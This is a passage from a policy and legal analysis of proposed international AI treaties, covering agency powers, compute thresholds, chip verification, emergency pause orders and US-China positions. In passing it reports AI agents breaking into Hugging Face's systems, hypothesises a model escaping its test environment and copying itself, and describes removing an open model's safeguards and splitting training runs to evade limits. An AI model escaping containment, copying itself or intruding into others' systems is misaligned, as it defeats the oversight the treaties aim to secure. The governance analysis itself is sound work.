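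A majority of the council can approve changes that the secretariat proposes to the training limits, the size of a covered cluster, the methods of verification and the boundaries of restricted research. The definition of "dangerous AI activities" may also be "elaborated and modified through the operation of the Treaty", but it mentions no vote. Because the definition also determines when the agency may demand to inspect a suspected site, an agency that widened it could demand inspections in more cases without any change to the inspection clause.

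Changes to the purposes of an article or to the voting rules count as amendments, which a single member can block. The draft therefore requires a simple majority for technical changes and unanimity for fundamental ones, but it names no court to decide which kind a change is. Suppose the council lowered the training limit from 10^24 to 10^21 FLOP. The agency could call this a new number in an existing rule. An outvoted member could answer that it is a fundamental revision, because it bans training that nobody previously had to report. Under the draft, the dispute would go to the same council that made the change. Oddly, exempting one activity from the limit, such as training for self-driving cars, takes two thirds of the council, but raising the limit for everyone takes only a simple majority.

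Scher and colleagues propose a council that starts with two members, the United States and China, and may admit others later. A Coalition Technical Body can change the same definitions as the Superintelligence Agency, but any council member can veto its decisions. The council itself decides by consensus. Amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees on them, and other countries can only make recommendations. The United States or China could therefore block any expansion of the agreement, but it could change in almost any respect without the consent of countries outside the council, such as Brazil or Kenya. A country that objected could leave on a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its large chip clusters.

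The later draft also replaces some prohibitions with a list of permitted techniques. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve any training run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts, and the developer may use only techniques on the list. A newly invented technique is therefore illegal until the Technical Body adds it, which spares the agency an argument about implied powers. Under a list of prohibitions, the agency would have to show that an existing ban covered the new technique.

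Belfield outlines an agency but supplies no treaty text. It would develop safety standards for the most advanced models, monitor compliance and help spread the benefits of AI. It would grow in five steps, from tests by national AI safety institutes to trial inspections of data centres, and so would acquire most of its powers after its founding. Belfield thinks an agency of American allies without China is the more likely outcome, and expects the early arrangements to create their own pressure for "closing loopholes, harmonising standards and preventing free-riding".

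| | MIRI, book draft | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granted in words | Limits on training; monitoring of large clusters and chip factories; inspection of suspected sites | The same, plus approval of each run above 10^22 FLOP and limits on chip production | Setting standards, monitoring compliance, sharing benefits; later, inspecting the largest clusters |
| What the agency may redefine | Training limits, cluster size, verification methods, restricted research, "dangerous AI activities" | The same, plus the list of permitted techniques, unless a council member vetoes the change | Its own standards |
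| Left open | Who decides whether a change is fundamental; what happens if a state rejects every inspector | Who joins the council later; how members without a seat can resist a change | Voting, amendment, access to undeclared sites |

### Inspecting the hidden data centre

Under either MIRI draft, the agency would not need an implied power to visit the undeclared data centre. Members must register every large cluster, and inspectors may enter "suspected sites" when the agency has credible information about dangerous AI activities. That term covers breaches of the rules on chips as well as training.

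Under the book draft, an inspection starts with a member's request or a finding by the agency's own analysts. A majority of the council must approve it, and the inspected state must then open the site within 24 hours. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. Both the inspected state and the requesting state must approve the inspection team's members. A country does not have to accept more than 20 such inspections a year, although a majority of the council can change that number.

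Scher and colleagues write that they modelled this on the challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention, but both drafts reverse its voting rule. A chemical inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the council vote to stop it, which would be 12 votes on a council of 15. If six members supported an inspection, four opposed it and five abstained, it would proceed under the chemical rule but fail under the book draft, which requires eight votes in favour. Under the later draft, an objection from either the United States or China would be enough to stop it. The Chemical Weapons Convention also keeps the accused state out of the decision, but neither MIRI draft does. The American government could therefore veto an inspection of an American site under the later draft.

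The veto in the later text can be defended, because the text assumes that the United States and China will rely mainly on their own intelligence services and requires the Technical Body to pass everything it learns to both. Either country might also refuse to sign without a veto. But a third country that suspected one of them could not force an inspection.

The rule on approving the team lets a government keep a rival's spies out of a data centre that may hold trade secrets or military data. It also lets that government delay an inspection by rejecting one name after another until the 24 hours run out. The agency is supposed to keep lists of inspectors whom members have approved in advance, but the drafts set no minimum number and do not provide for a state that approves nobody. The agency could argue that a duty to give access within a day implies a duty to accept a reasonable team. That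 argument would be strong, since the right of inspection would otherwise be worthless, but the state could still point to the word "approved".

The annual limit matters more as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find sites with 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and expect sites with fewer than 100 to be difficult to find. Most suspicions would therefore concern small sites, and a large country might have thousands of them. Twenty inspections a year would cover very few, so the agency would soon have reason to ask for more. In the book draft, a majority of the council could grant that request, so the limit protects a state only while it has enough allies on the council to block an increase.

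Belfield would confine inspections to the largest clusters, where staff might open randomly chosen racks to check that nobody had tampered with the monitoring equipment. The proposal does not mention undeclared sites, so the agency would have to rely on its purpose clause to justify inspecting them. That clause borrows from the IAEA's Statute and would have the agency ensure, "so far as it is able", that nobody develops advanced AI in an unsafe manner. The agency would stress the word "ensure", and a reluctant state would reply that the agency is not able to enter sites its members never opened to it.

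### How quickly a compute limit goes out of date

Scher and colleagues set their limit slightly below the leading models of the time to leave a margin for efficiency gains. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, had taken about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The drafters relied on an older estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate that it falls to about a sixth.

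If the compute needed to train a given model falls sixfold each year, a model that needs 10^24 FLOP when the treaty is signed will need about 1.7 × 10^23 a year later and 2.8 × 10^22 after two years. It will reach the reporting threshold of 10^22 after about 2.6 years (6^2.6 ≈ 100). Developers could then train models as capable as those the treaty was meant to ban, without having to report them. If the compute needed fell threefold each year, this would take about 4.2 years.

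The rule on clusters weakens at the same pace. Sixteen H100s at peak speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Real training runs fall short of peak speed, but Scher and colleagues also get a week by assuming the chips run at half the higher peak speed that less precise numbers allow. At signing, someone with an undeclared cluster of the permitted size would need two years to train a forbidden model. After 2.6 years of sixfold annual progress, they could train an equally capable model in a week.

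To preserve the two-year delay, the agency would have to cut the permitted cluster to fewer than three chips after one year and to less than half a chip after two. Lowering the limit would soon stop working, because it would cover ordinary people's computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those and think it would be morally undesirable to try. This is their main reason for also restricting research. If the research ban held, efficiency would improve much more slowly and the limits could stay where they were. The sixfold figure therefore applies if the ban fails or if research continues during prolonged negotiations.

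Belfield's proposal, by contrast, would raise the threshold over time so that it covered only a few of the largest models. It would start at about 10^26 FLOP, the level in a 2023 US executive order that has since been revoked. If developers learned to build leading models with less compute than that, the treaty would miss them, and raising the threshold would make it miss more. Belfield accepts that the case for the plan would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly, because the plan assumes that the most advanced models will keep needing more compute.

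Outsiders often cannot tell how much compute went into a model. Scher and colleagues had confident estimates for only some of the notable models they compared, because too little data was public. An agency therefore could not enforce a compute threshold by studying finished models alone. It would have to see the developer's records or measure the chips, so it would have a good argument that a duty to enforce the threshold implies access to both.

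In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) recommend that an expert panel revise such thresholds regularly and that regulators be able to change them quickly. They cite the EU's AI Act, under which the European Commission can update the threshold without full approval by the European Parliament. They would also tie each change to evidence, lowering the threshold when a model reaches a given test score with less computation than its predecessors needed. Similarly, the MIRI drafts allow the agency to test models trained within the limits to learn whether the limits need revision. A government would find it easier to accept a lower threshold if it followed from published tests than if a majority had simply preferred it.

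Compute limits cannot address some risks. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) gives as its main examples small models that anyone can download and run on ordinary hardware. Researchers removed a model's safeguards with as few as ten training examples, for less than 20 cents. To prevent this, an agency would need a say over who may publish a model, and a duty to limit large training runs does not imply that power.

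### What inspectors can verify in 2026

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips by how close they were to use. As of April 2026, inspectors could already visit data centres, examine cloud companies' billing records and measure a site's electricity use. They cannot tell AI training from a climate simulation by electricity use alone. Software that also analyses network traffic and chip activity has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy in cooperative settings, but nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises the work.

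The technology for checking a chip's location is nearly ready. A trusted server sends the chip a coded message and times the reply. Since no signal travels faster than light, a quick reply proves that the chip is near the server. A few dozen servers could cover the world, at an estimated cost of less than a million dollars over several years.

The methods a treaty between rivals most needs are further off. One is a tamper-resistant meter inside each chip that counts the chip's operations. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such meters, and another four years to get them into enough of the world's chips. Another method would let a developer prove how it had trained a model. The developer would save copies of the model at intervals during training, and inspectors would later repeat a few stretches of the training on a computer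 both sides trusted, to see whether the results matched. Researchers have described such protocols but have not yet made them secure and efficient enough for this purpose.

*Verification of Frontier AI*, a June 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, listed the amount of compute, its location and its division between training and running models among the things that inspectors could already verify or would soon be able to. The experts disagreed about verification built into hardware. Optimists expected production at scale within two years, for tens of millions of dollars, while pessimists thought such verification impossible between rival states.

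Ansari argues that such hardware need not be tamper-proof. The IAEA's seals show that someone has opened a container, but they do not physically stop a government from opening it. A state could break into individual chips in a laboratory, but doing so to thousands would be impractical and would leave traces. The argument is convincing for chips already in a data centre but weaker where the state controls the factory, because engineers could build a hidden flaw into a whole production run.

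An agency will need on-site inspectors until chips can report reliably on themselves. Better hardware could reduce the number of visits, but it could also turn a monitoring power into a power to compel. Ansari describes a scheme in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires, and such a licence needs much the same secure hardware as a meter. Scher and colleagues expressly allow the council to disable chips remotely. The book draft mentions only on-chip "mechanisms", but it also lets the agency limit chips' speed and require owners to switch off hardware it cannot verify. With those clauses, the agency could plausibly claim an implied power to disable chips remotely, which it could not do under a treaty that covered only monitoring.

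### Which extensions would need new consent

Under either MIRI draft, the agency would not need an implied power to lower the training limits, because the treaty expressly grants that power. If a treaty stated a number and no way to change it, the agency would need an amendment or an adjustment clause like the ozone treaty's, because it can interpret words such as "adequate" or "declared" but cannot interpret 10^24 as 10^23.

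The agency could, however, change how it counts training compute. Ansari cites a calculation that a developer could hide the training of BLOOM, an open model that took 5.8 × 10^23 FLOP, by dividing it into 58 runs of 10^22 each. A developer could also train a large model, never release it, and use its output to train a smaller one that stays under the limit. The agency could decide to count linked runs as one, and to add the compute used for the unreleased model to the smaller model's total. Both interpretations would keep the limit from becoming meaningless, and a court would probably accept them. Nuclear inspectors similarly used environmental samples to detect more under their existing rules.

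Extending the rules to smaller clusters raises a similar legal question but would meet more resistance. Scher and colleagues mention a possible cut from 16 chips to eight, which would bring in more universities and small companies. Each cut would be a technical change under the drafts, but at some point an agency created to watch data centres would be watching private citizens. A member could reasonably argue that this changed the purpose of the rule and required an amendment. Here too, the agency might achieve part of its aim by interpretation. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters on computers scattered across continents, using ordinary internet connections. Both MIRI drafts treat chips that work together over a network as one cluster. An agency whose treaty did not mention networks could adopt the same reading, because a size limit would be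 unenforceable if developers could avoid it by splitting their chips between two buildings.

Chips that run finished models are a harder case, because monitoring in both drafts is meant to prevent prohibited activities such as large-scale training, and running a finished model is not training. Scher and colleagues wrote that as of August 2025 existing models did not obviously seem able to advance the creation of superintelligence by themselves, which made the inspectors' job easier. By December 2026 AI systems were writing most of the leading laboratories' code and doing a growing share of their research, so an agency would have good reason to ask what finished models were doing.

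The agency could probably learn a good deal about how chips are used without new consent. Inspectors cannot rule out secret training unless they know what else the chips are doing, and the book draft lets them verify "total chip usage". The drafts also restrict research into better training methods no matter who does it, so the agency could plausibly apply that restriction to a model doing such research. Forbidding other uses would go much further. If the agency tried to stop companies from running models that help with cyberattacks, the companies could argue that the treaty exists to prevent superintelligence, and the principle of speciality would support them.

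Inspectors would also find such a ban difficult to enforce. Scher and colleagues suggest slowing the connections between chips, because training with current methods needs much faster connections than running a model does. This would hinder training while still allowing models to run, but inspectors wouldn't be able to see what a finished model is being asked to do. The method also becomes less reliable as developers learn to train over slow connections.

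If a treaty did not cover AI research, an agency would need new consent from member states to regulate it. The agency could argue, as Scher and colleagues do for their research ban, that limits on chips fail if algorithms keep improving. But the International Court of Justice rejected similar reasoning in 1996, when the World Health Organization argued that preventing the health effects of nuclear war required an opinion on whether using nuclear weapons was legal. A ban on publishing or teaching certain ideas would also affect people who own no large computers, and in some countries it would raise constitutional questions about free speech.

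Where a treaty covers research, the agency's reach depends on the definition of restricted research, which the agency can change. Scher and colleagues estimate that leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom some hundreds are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of the field. A modest change to the definition could therefore multiply the number of people the agency watches. The book draft covers AI methods other than machine learning from the start. The narrower November text covers only research that would materially advance superintelligence or undermine verification, and it expressly permits work on particular applications such as medical diagnosis.

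Belfield's agency could gain influence over all four subjects without any of these legal arguments. Under a companion treaty, the Secure Chips Agreement, members would sell large quantities of advanced chips only to countries the agency had found compliant with its standards. If the agency tightened a standard, a government could lawfully refuse to comply but would lose access to new chips. The ozone treaty's fund gained influence similarly, by attaching conditions to money that governments wanted. The agency's leverage would last only while a few allied countries controlled the chip supply, and China is investing heavily in its own chip industry.

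### The risk of abuse

An agency that can redefine which activities count as dangerous, track chips and interview scientists could serve a repressive government. Ansari reports warnings that corrupt or oppressive officials could misuse chip registries, and that large AI companies could use compute controls against academic and open-source rivals. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that parts of their plan, including central control of AI hardware and the tracking of researchers, are open to authoritarian abuse.

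They reply that the present course is more dangerous. If a private company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, between one and ten people might control the most powerful technology in history. Their agreement would prevent this and give governments time to prepare. They also point out that governments already inspect nuclear plants and restrict exports and some kinds of research. They suggest that shared control, narrow powers and transparency would reduce the danger. In their notes on amendments, they justify careful review partly by the risk that "overzealous actors" might impose misguided restrictions.

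Scher and colleagues compare their agreement with an uncontrolled race, and anyone who shares their view of superintelligence will find the comparison persuasive. But a government might want to stop the race and still insist on voting before the agency extends its powers. The promise of narrow powers is also hard to reconcile with definitions that the agency can widen. Scher and colleagues did narrow some powers in the November text. The book draft would let the agency monitor researchers' employment and whereabouts, while the November text mentions only their employment and lets a researcher's home country oversee interviews.

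The vetoes in the November text would protect the American and Chinese governments from an overreaching agency but would do little for the people it monitors. Under both drafts, a scientist may ask the agency's research division to clarify or change a restriction. If the division refuses, the scientist cannot appeal to an independent body. Yassin Kadi was in the same position when the Security Council froze his assets in 2001.

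## Emergency orders by an AI agency

Inspectors might find that a model has become dangerous while its developer is still training it, and the agency's members might need weeks to agree on a response. Some governments would then want the agency to act before its members agree. "Emergency action" could mean declaring that an emergency exists, recommending measures, ordering a developer or a state to stop, or using force.

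### What existing organizations may do without consent

The WHO's director-general can declare a health emergency over the affected state's objection and recommend measures, but no state has to follow them. The UN Security Council is one of the few organizations that can give orders. It can also authorize force, but relies on willing members for troops. The African Union claims a right in its founding treaty to intervene in a member state over genocide and other grave crimes, but has never sent troops on that basis.

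The International Seabed Authority, which regulates mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters, can give orders directly to companies. If a company's exploration threatens serious harm to the marine environment, the authority's secretary-general can take temporary measures for up to 90 days or until its council of member states decides what to do. The council can order the company to suspend its work. If the company does not comply promptly, the council must take practical measures itself or arrange for others to do so. Before testing mining equipment, a company must guarantee that it can carry out such orders.

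The state that sponsors the company cannot veto any of this, but the company accepted the rules in a contract and works where no state is sovereign. An AI developer's data centre stands on a state's territory, so the agency would need that state's government to help enforce an order.

National rules on stopping AI systems are also limited. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) examined 40 legal and policy instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam. Only seven contained binding requirements on stopping a system, and none fully specified how to coordinate a stop or when the system could run again.

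### The emergency clauses in the drafts

MIRI's book draft lets the director-general immediately change the training limits, the size of chip cluster that members must declare, and the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. If council members can't reach consensus within 24 hours, a majority of those present and voting decides. Because ten of the 15 members make a quorum, six could also let the change lapse by staying away. But the clause does not stop the director-general from issuing the same change again after it lapses.

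The clause on pause orders is shorter and gives the agency more freedom. If monitoring reveals "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors", the agency can pause a training run, or a class of runs, until it considers them safe. It does not specify which organ decides, require a vote or set an end date.

The agency could therefore avoid the 30-day rule by indefinitely pausing every monitored run above 10^23 FLOP instead of lowering the training limit from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP. The council oversees the secretariat and could presumably tell it to lift the pause, but this would require a majority against the pause, whereas the 30-day rule would require a majority in favor of it.

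The agency has no armed forces, so the draft leaves the use of force to member states. Any member may take "Protective Actions" if there is credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence, or is about to, in breach of the treaty's limits. These actions can include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes, even against states outside the treaty. They must be necessary and proportionate, and the acting state must publish its targets and its conditions for stopping. It must first try other measures, such as sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, except in an emergency, when it would be most likely to strike. The other members promise not to retaliate. The council reviews the action only afterwards, and the draft does not bar the acting state from voting.

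The emergency clauses are more dangerous together. The draft presumes that any training above the limits aims at superintelligence unless the agency has explicitly authorized it. Suppose a developer reports a run of 2 × 10^23 FLOP, and the agency approves it by failing to reply within 30 days. If the director-general then lowers the limit to 10^23, the run exceeds the limit without explicit authorization. A hostile government could cite the presumption to justify attacking the data centre, although it would still have to show that force was necessary.

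Scher and colleagues defend the clause on force in their November text. They argue that states would use force with or without a treaty, that an open threat deters violations, and that a written clause can include protections against misuse. They also chose short deadlines for settling disputes, hoping governments would wait for a ruling before acting. These are good reasons to regulate force, but a treaty cannot make it lawful against states that never joined. The UN Charter permits self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and its obligations prevail over those in other treaties.

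The November text keeps the 30-day rule and the pause order, but the American and Chinese vetoes apply to both. Either government could therefore cancel a pause order against its own developers, and the council could find an American strike disproportionate only if the American government agreed.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes that national AI safety institutes test every model above a compute threshold at intervals during its development. If the institutes judged the risk unacceptable, member states would have to ensure that development paused. A government can already give orders to companies on its territory, so this plan needs much less new authority than MIRI's. But the paper does not explain what happens if the developer's home institute thinks a model is safe and the other institutes disagree. The "pause button" that Al Ramiah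 and colleagues propose is a permanent block on training above a critical compute threshold, so it would not stop a dangerous run below that level.

### A dangerous training run

Suppose a developer in a member state is training a model with 5 × 10^23 FLOP on 1,000 H100 chips. At 40 per cent of the chips' peak speed, training takes about 15 days. Halfway through, with a little over a week left, inspectors discover that the model has escaped its test environment and copied itself to another computer. The government says the developer has the problem under control and refuses to intervene.

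| | Treaty that allows only inspection and reporting | MIRI's book draft |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | The director-general asks the government to stop the run, requests more access and alerts the board | The agency orders a pause; the director-general can also lower the training limit for everyone |
| Day 7 | The board can call for a pause and notify the Security Council | If the state has ignored the order, the council can find a violation, demand that it give up chips and call for sanctions |
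| Day 30 | The model is finished; the agency can only report and persuade | The lower limit lapses unless the council approves it; the pause order continues |

Under a treaty like the IAEA's, the director-general's first difficulty is that nobody has clearly broken a rule, since the developer declared the run and admitted the inspectors. The director-general could still go to the Security Council, because the IAEA's Statute requires the agency to notify the Council of questions within its competence, whether or not a state is in breach. A public warning would be harder to justify. The WHO based its SARS warnings partly on reports from outside official channels, but these inspectors learned of the danger inside a company's data centre. The Statute forbids the IAEA's director-general and staff from disclosing industrial secrets and other confidential information they learn through their duties.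 An AI agency with the same rule could tell its board about the model but might not be free to tell the public.

Under MIRI's book draft, the agency can act on day 1, but it depends on the government to enforce the order. If the government ignores the order, another member can start the dispute procedure, which gives the government 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could therefore find a violation on about day 7, just before training ends. Once training ends, a pause order is of little use, because it covers training runs and the danger then comes from running or copying the finished model.

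The agency might also not know whom to order. In July 2026, about 700 agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Perez reports that Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and that OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later.

Perez also had two language models classify 1,213 incidents of AI harm, and found that nobody had stopped the system in about 80 per cent of them. Where a stop was possible, the technical means were usually missing for AI agents, while legal or institutional authority was usually missing for informational and economic harms. A treaty that lets an agency order a stop should therefore require developers to maintain the means to carry it out.

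### Does speed justify an implied power?

A director-general whose treaty allowed only inspection and reporting might claim an implied power to stop the run. The director-general would argue that the danger is growing faster than members can decide, that the agency cannot do its duty without stopping the run, that nobody else can act in time, and that an unnecessary pause would do little harm compared with a catastrophe.

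The danger would certainly develop faster than states could amend the treaty or adopt a new protocol. But a board can meet by video and vote within a day or two, so the need for speed is a better argument for a fast voting procedure than for letting the staff act alone.

Whether the agency needs to stop the training run depends on its duties. If the treaty requires it only to inspect and report, its duty ends once it reports, and even the broad 1949 test for implied powers would not let it stop the run. A duty to prevent dangerous AI would make the argument for an implied power much stronger. But drafters in 2026 can hardly claim that they did not foresee the problem, since 21 governments warned in September that AI systems had escaped safety tests. If the drafters leave out a power to stop training, a court will probably infer that the omission was deliberate.

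In an emergency, a national government can often act in time without the agency. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models for everyone. The government had no law specifically for stopping AI systems, so it used export controls. An agency would have more reason to act alone if the developer's home government were unwilling to act. But that government would also be the most likely to reject an order with a doubtful legal basis, although a nervous developer might still obey it.

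Comparing costs strongly favours a short pause. If a chip rents for $2 an hour, stopping 1,000 of them for a week wastes about $340,000, which is a small price if the model might be seriously dangerous. The same argument cannot justify pausing a whole class of runs for a year, which would cost far more and also delay useful models.

Opponents would answer that emergency powers outlive the emergency. Kreuder-Sonnen expects this to be the usual outcome, according to the University of Jena's *Research Projects*. Emergency powers over AI may be especially likely to last. Doctors can see when an epidemic is over, but once people know how to train a dangerous model, the agency can always say that the risk continues.

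But officials don't necessarily abuse a power that lasts. Members kept the WHO's power to issue travel warnings because they found the warnings useful, and they wrote limits on it. In an essay for E-International Relations, Kreuder-Sonnen accepts that the WHO's assertiveness during SARS may have saved lives, and warns that organizations without written emergency rules tend to act informally, secretly and outside the law. That is a good argument for putting an emergency power in the treaty. Speed is another, because a director-general with an express power would not have to spend the first day of an emergency defending the agency's authority.

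### Limits on an emergency order

A time limit works only if the treaty also forbids the director-general from renewing an order on the same facts. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) considers a fixed end date for a whole agreement, followed by a vote on extension. Everyone can tell when the date has arrived, and earlier treaties offer good precedents. But developers who expect the limits to lapse can use the wait to prepare for a larger effort, and lobbyists know when to press governments. These problems would be serious in a ban lasting years but matter less in a 30-day pause, whose main purpose is to give inspectors time to investigate.

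Requiring later approval of an emergency order protects a developer best if the order expires unless members vote to keep it. MIRI's 30-day rule works this way, and the drafters could easily extend it to pause orders. They could also bar the developer's home state from voting, as the Chemical Weapons Convention bars the accused state from voting on a challenge inspection.

Neither MIRI draft provides for court review. The International Seabed Authority's members do allow it, and two mining companies used it in 2026, according to the authority's *Provisional Measures Orders prescribed by the Seabed Disputes Chamber* (2026). On 30 May, Nauru Ocean Resources and Tonga Offshore Mining asked an international court to suspend the authority's inquiry into whether they had breached their contracts. On 18 July the judges unanimously ordered the authority to follow due process and to explain its procedures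 and questions so that the companies could respond meaningfully, but they did not order it to suspend the inquiry.

Seven weeks is quick for an international court, but it is more than three times as long as the training run in the example. A 30-day order would also have expired by then. Courts would therefore be more useful against pauses that last for months. Companies brought this case themselves, whereas a developer under either MIRI draft would have to persuade its government to raise a dispute, and the council would decide it.

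A court also needs a standard to apply, and "worrisome" behaviour is a poor one. Scholefield and colleagues describe a disagreement over what should justify a pause. Righetti, a researcher they cite, points out that a model that can answer questions about biology cannot necessarily help a novice build a weapon. Righetti wants tests that would persuade policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would instead make developers provide evidence that their models are safe. A controlled trial would take too long in an emergency. But current tests cannot certify that a model is safe, so an agency that demanded proof of safety could pause almost any model.

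Drafters could instead list events that inspectors can confirm from computer logs within hours, such as a model escaping its test environment, copying itself or disabling its monitoring. No list will cover every danger, so for unlisted dangers the treaty could give the director-general a broader power that lasts only a few days.

An order should also identify the fault that the developer must correct. Anthropic fully restored access to its models on 1 July 2026, after training a filter that blocked the method of bypassing safeguards the government had cited. But the government had published neither its order nor a specific national security finding, and Anthropic disputed that anyone had shown harm. If an AI agency had to publish its reasons, with trade secrets removed, the developer would know what to correct and members could tell when the order was no longer justified.

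## When the leading AI states disagree

In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, but it does not want an international agency to have similar authority. On 22 September President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly that he rejected "any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Jerusalem Post's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face execs to brief UNSC on AI dangers, capabilities*. The next day his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warned the Security Council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The word "drift" suggests that the American government also distrusts discussion forums that might later gain authority.

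### American, Chinese and British aims

France had called the meeting, the Council's first on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) summarizes France's argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace because it makes dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, biology and chemistry easier to obtain. The Council reasoned similarly about terrorism in 2001. If it declared advanced AI a threat to peace, it could impose rules on every state without a new treaty, but the United States could veto any such resolution.

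The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* reports that Kratsios had told the Council a year earlier that his government would "totally reject" efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control of AI. Part of the reason is rivalry with China. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, the administration complained in its July 2025 AI plan of "burdensome regulations" and growing Chinese influence in international bodies. Washington would rather set the world's standards by exporting American technology.

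China's ambassador took the opposite position at the September meeting, in line with China's earlier statements. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the Security Council's High-level Meeting* (2025) reports Ma as saying that countries urgently need to reach a consensus on the global governance of AI. But China's record in other organizations gives little reason to expect it would welcome inspectors. It supported reporting Iran to the Security Council in 2006, but it voted against reporting North Korea in 1993 and Iran in September 2026, and against letting the chemical weapons inspectorate name attackers. The World AI Cooperation Organization, which China founded in July, does not carry out inspections.

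Both countries are among the six major powers that Stanciuc lists as missing from the 21-country statement on AI oversight. The six had no common position, since France had brought the subject to the Security Council and Britain wanted an agreement of its own. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said that Britain would use its G20 presidency in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four aims: people should be able to control AI systems, developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage the risks, and AI should serve the public good.

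In a transcript in Liam Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham told a committee of MPs that the independent experts might work inside the AI companies. Byrne, one of the MPs, replied that Anthropic had recently redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about it. Experts who work inside a company with its permission can learn a great deal, but they cannot look for a data centre that the company or its government has hidden.

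Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting this agreement ahead of its own AI legislation. Britain's AI Security Institute is due to publish details of proposed standards before G20 leaders meet in Miami in mid-December. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek report based on Politico's, describes a very tight timetable and a need to reconcile American reservations with Chinese ambitions. The G20 decides by consensus and has no permanent staff, so unless the compact creates a secretariat, nobody will have the job of interpreting its broad aims. The British institute could gain influence instead, because Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, but it would still answer to the British government.

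### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China have agreed on something much narrower, a channel for handling AI-related incidents. Both governments announced it on 26 September after a summit in Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, wanted each government to be able to warn the other quickly if one of its models was involved in a serious incident. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

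Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump said afterwards that they favoured "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what "minimum" meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Bessent reported a more definite result, that no major military operation should begin without human involvement.

The channel relies on each government to report on its own models, so it would not reveal a data centre that a government wanted to hide. A government may also not know it has something to report. In July OpenAI took four days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The channel has no secretariat or assembly that could claim further powers for it, and both governments will have to agree to any extension. The channel could still limit the growth of a future agency, because the two countries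 would have less reason to take their most serious incidents to a wider body.

### How a state can hold an agency back

A state has no obligations to an agency it never joins. If it already has the chips and the leading AI companies, it loses little by staying out, so drafters tend to offer it a guaranteed seat or a veto to persuade it to join. Those terms can later let the state stop the agency from expanding its powers.

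A state can vote against giving the agency a new power, but it needs enough allies to win. Russia voted against letting the chemical weapons inspectorate name attackers and lost. A state with a veto can block a decision alone, but only in the body whose rules grant that veto. Russia has one in the Security Council, and the chemical weapons vote was held because a majority wanted to get around it.

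Withholding money would probably do less harm than withholding expertise. Under the UN's current scale, the United States owes 22 per cent of the regular budget and China about 20 per cent. If an AI agency used that scale and had a budget of $200 million, an American refusal to pay would cost it $44 million, and the other members would have to pay 28 per cent more to make up the difference. The governments that signed the September statement could afford this. They would find it much harder to replace engineers who have trained the most advanced models, because most of those engineers work for a few companies. The engineers' governments could use secrecy or export laws to stop them from advising foreign inspectors.

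A state can also refuse access, as North Korea did in 1993, or argue that the agency is acting illegally. Legal objections seldom stop an organization, because few disputes reach a court, but they give other governments a respectable reason to abstain. They can also prevent a practice from being treated as evidence that all the parties agree, as they did in the dispute over the right to strike. American statements against global governance could have the same effect if a UN body began to regulate AI, since the United States is a party to the UN Charter.

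Building a rival body takes longer. The World AI Cooperation Organization could offer its members standards and technical help without inspections. A government that disliked an AI inspectorate's demands could point to the organization as an alternative, although it was not set up to oppose an inspectorate, since none exists.

Leaving is the most drastic step. Threatening to leave can win concessions, but a state that leaves loses its votes and its say over the budget. Governments rarely follow through on such threats, and a large AI state would usually do better to stay and obstruct, as the United States has done at the World Trade Organization.

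### An undeclared data centre in the United States

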